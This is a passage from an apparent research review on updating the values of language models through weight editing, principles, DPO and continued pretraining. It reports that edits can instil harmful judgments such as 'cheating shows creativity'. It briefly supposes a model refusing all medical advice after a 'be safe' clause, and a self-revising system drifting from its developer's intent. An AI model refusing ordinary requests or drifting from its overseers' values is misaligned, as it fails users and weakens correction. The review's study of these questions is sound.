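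The new judgments are unusual, to make the test harder. Most tests used GPT2-XL, a model from 2019. Ripa and Davies compared three editing methods. ROME changes the weights in one layer of the model, SERAC leaves the model unchanged and passes relevant questions to a second model, and IKE puts examples of the new judgment in the prompt. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a single layer and tried LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

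The table shows how often each method produced the new judgment, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the four frameworks. Rewording the action might change "stealing from a store" to "shoplifting from a retail outlet", and rewording the verb might change "is seen as" to "is considered".

| Method | Original wording | Reworded action | Reworded verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
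| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, carried over to new wordings better than any of the editing methods, although Ripa and Davies conclude that editing generally works better than fine-tuning. ROME did badly on reworded actions because it attaches the edit to the exact phrase for the action. On a smaller set of actions, it did somewhat better with the larger Llama 2 7B (0.47) than with GPT2-XL (0.30).

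The edits seemed to disturb little else. Ripa and Davies checked similar statements that should have kept the original judgment, such as one about tax evasion after an edit about stealing. On average, the probabilities changed by less than 0.003 with every method. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the original judgment may have been improbable before the edit. If a model gives the word "dishonesty" a probability of 0.002, an edit could eliminate the word and change its probability by only 0.002. Ripa and Davies acknowledge that their check for side effects was limited.

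It's also unclear how far these edits change values, since an edit may teach the model a new way to finish a sentence without changing how it weighs considerations. Rewording a statement doesn't test whether the model reasons from the new judgment, for example by recommending a lighter punishment for a student who cheated. Some of the new judgments also don't conflict with the originals, since funding conservation can protect both biodiversity and tourism.

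Stańczak and colleagues observed that researchers had studied editing and continual learning extensively for facts but had rarely used them to change values. This is still mostly true, though *CounterMoral* edits moral judgments, and *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) uses editing to steer the ethical behaviour of AI agents towards either beneficence or harm. However, *CounterMoral* replaces common judgments with unusual ones rather than older standards with newer ones. Its results also show that a method can work equally well for a change most people would consider a mistake, such as teaching a model that cheating shows creativity.

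### Revising principles and training examples

Written principles are easier to inspect than edited weights because anyone can read what changed, but their effects are harder to predict. Edelman and colleagues imagine a model told to be helpful that is asked for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without answering. Adding "but be safe" to the instruction after a model gives a harmful answer might make it refuse all medical advice. A new clause about AI-assisted writing could also change how a model treats ghostwriters or translators.

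Tomašev and colleagues suggest that principles that rely more on judgment than on fixed rules should, in theory, work better when conditions change. But the model's judgment also comes from its training, so that judgment may itself be outdated.

Fine-tuning on new examples can change a model's stances considerably, but not always in the intended direction. When Bhatia and colleagues used DPO to favor supportive answers, support rose by 0.85 on abortion but only by 0.25 on family and relationship values. When they favored opposing answers, opposition on abortion rose by 0.62. On family and relationship values, however, support rose by 0.21 and opposition by only 0.05. Developers therefore need to check the result on each topic.

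Examples can also teach a verdict without the reason for it. A model fine-tuned on answers that approve of AI-assisted cover letters might start approving of letters with invented experience. Including examples of both honest and dishonest AI-assisted letters, with different verdicts, would make it clearer that the verdict depends on whether the letter misleads the employer.

If methods that need fewer resources fail, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes continuing the model's pretraining on documents chosen to express the desired value, with fewer documents that express the unwanted one. It proposes this only for values it calls "pre-train locked". Selecting documents this way could also change what the model knows. For example, leaving out most criticism of AI-written letters might also leave out evidence of the harm they do.

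*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that new preference data and revised principles only replace one fixed target with another. It favours systems that can revise the concepts behind their values through experience. Such a system might correct an outdated value without waiting for its developer, but it could also drift, and the developer would still need a way to distinguish correction from drift.
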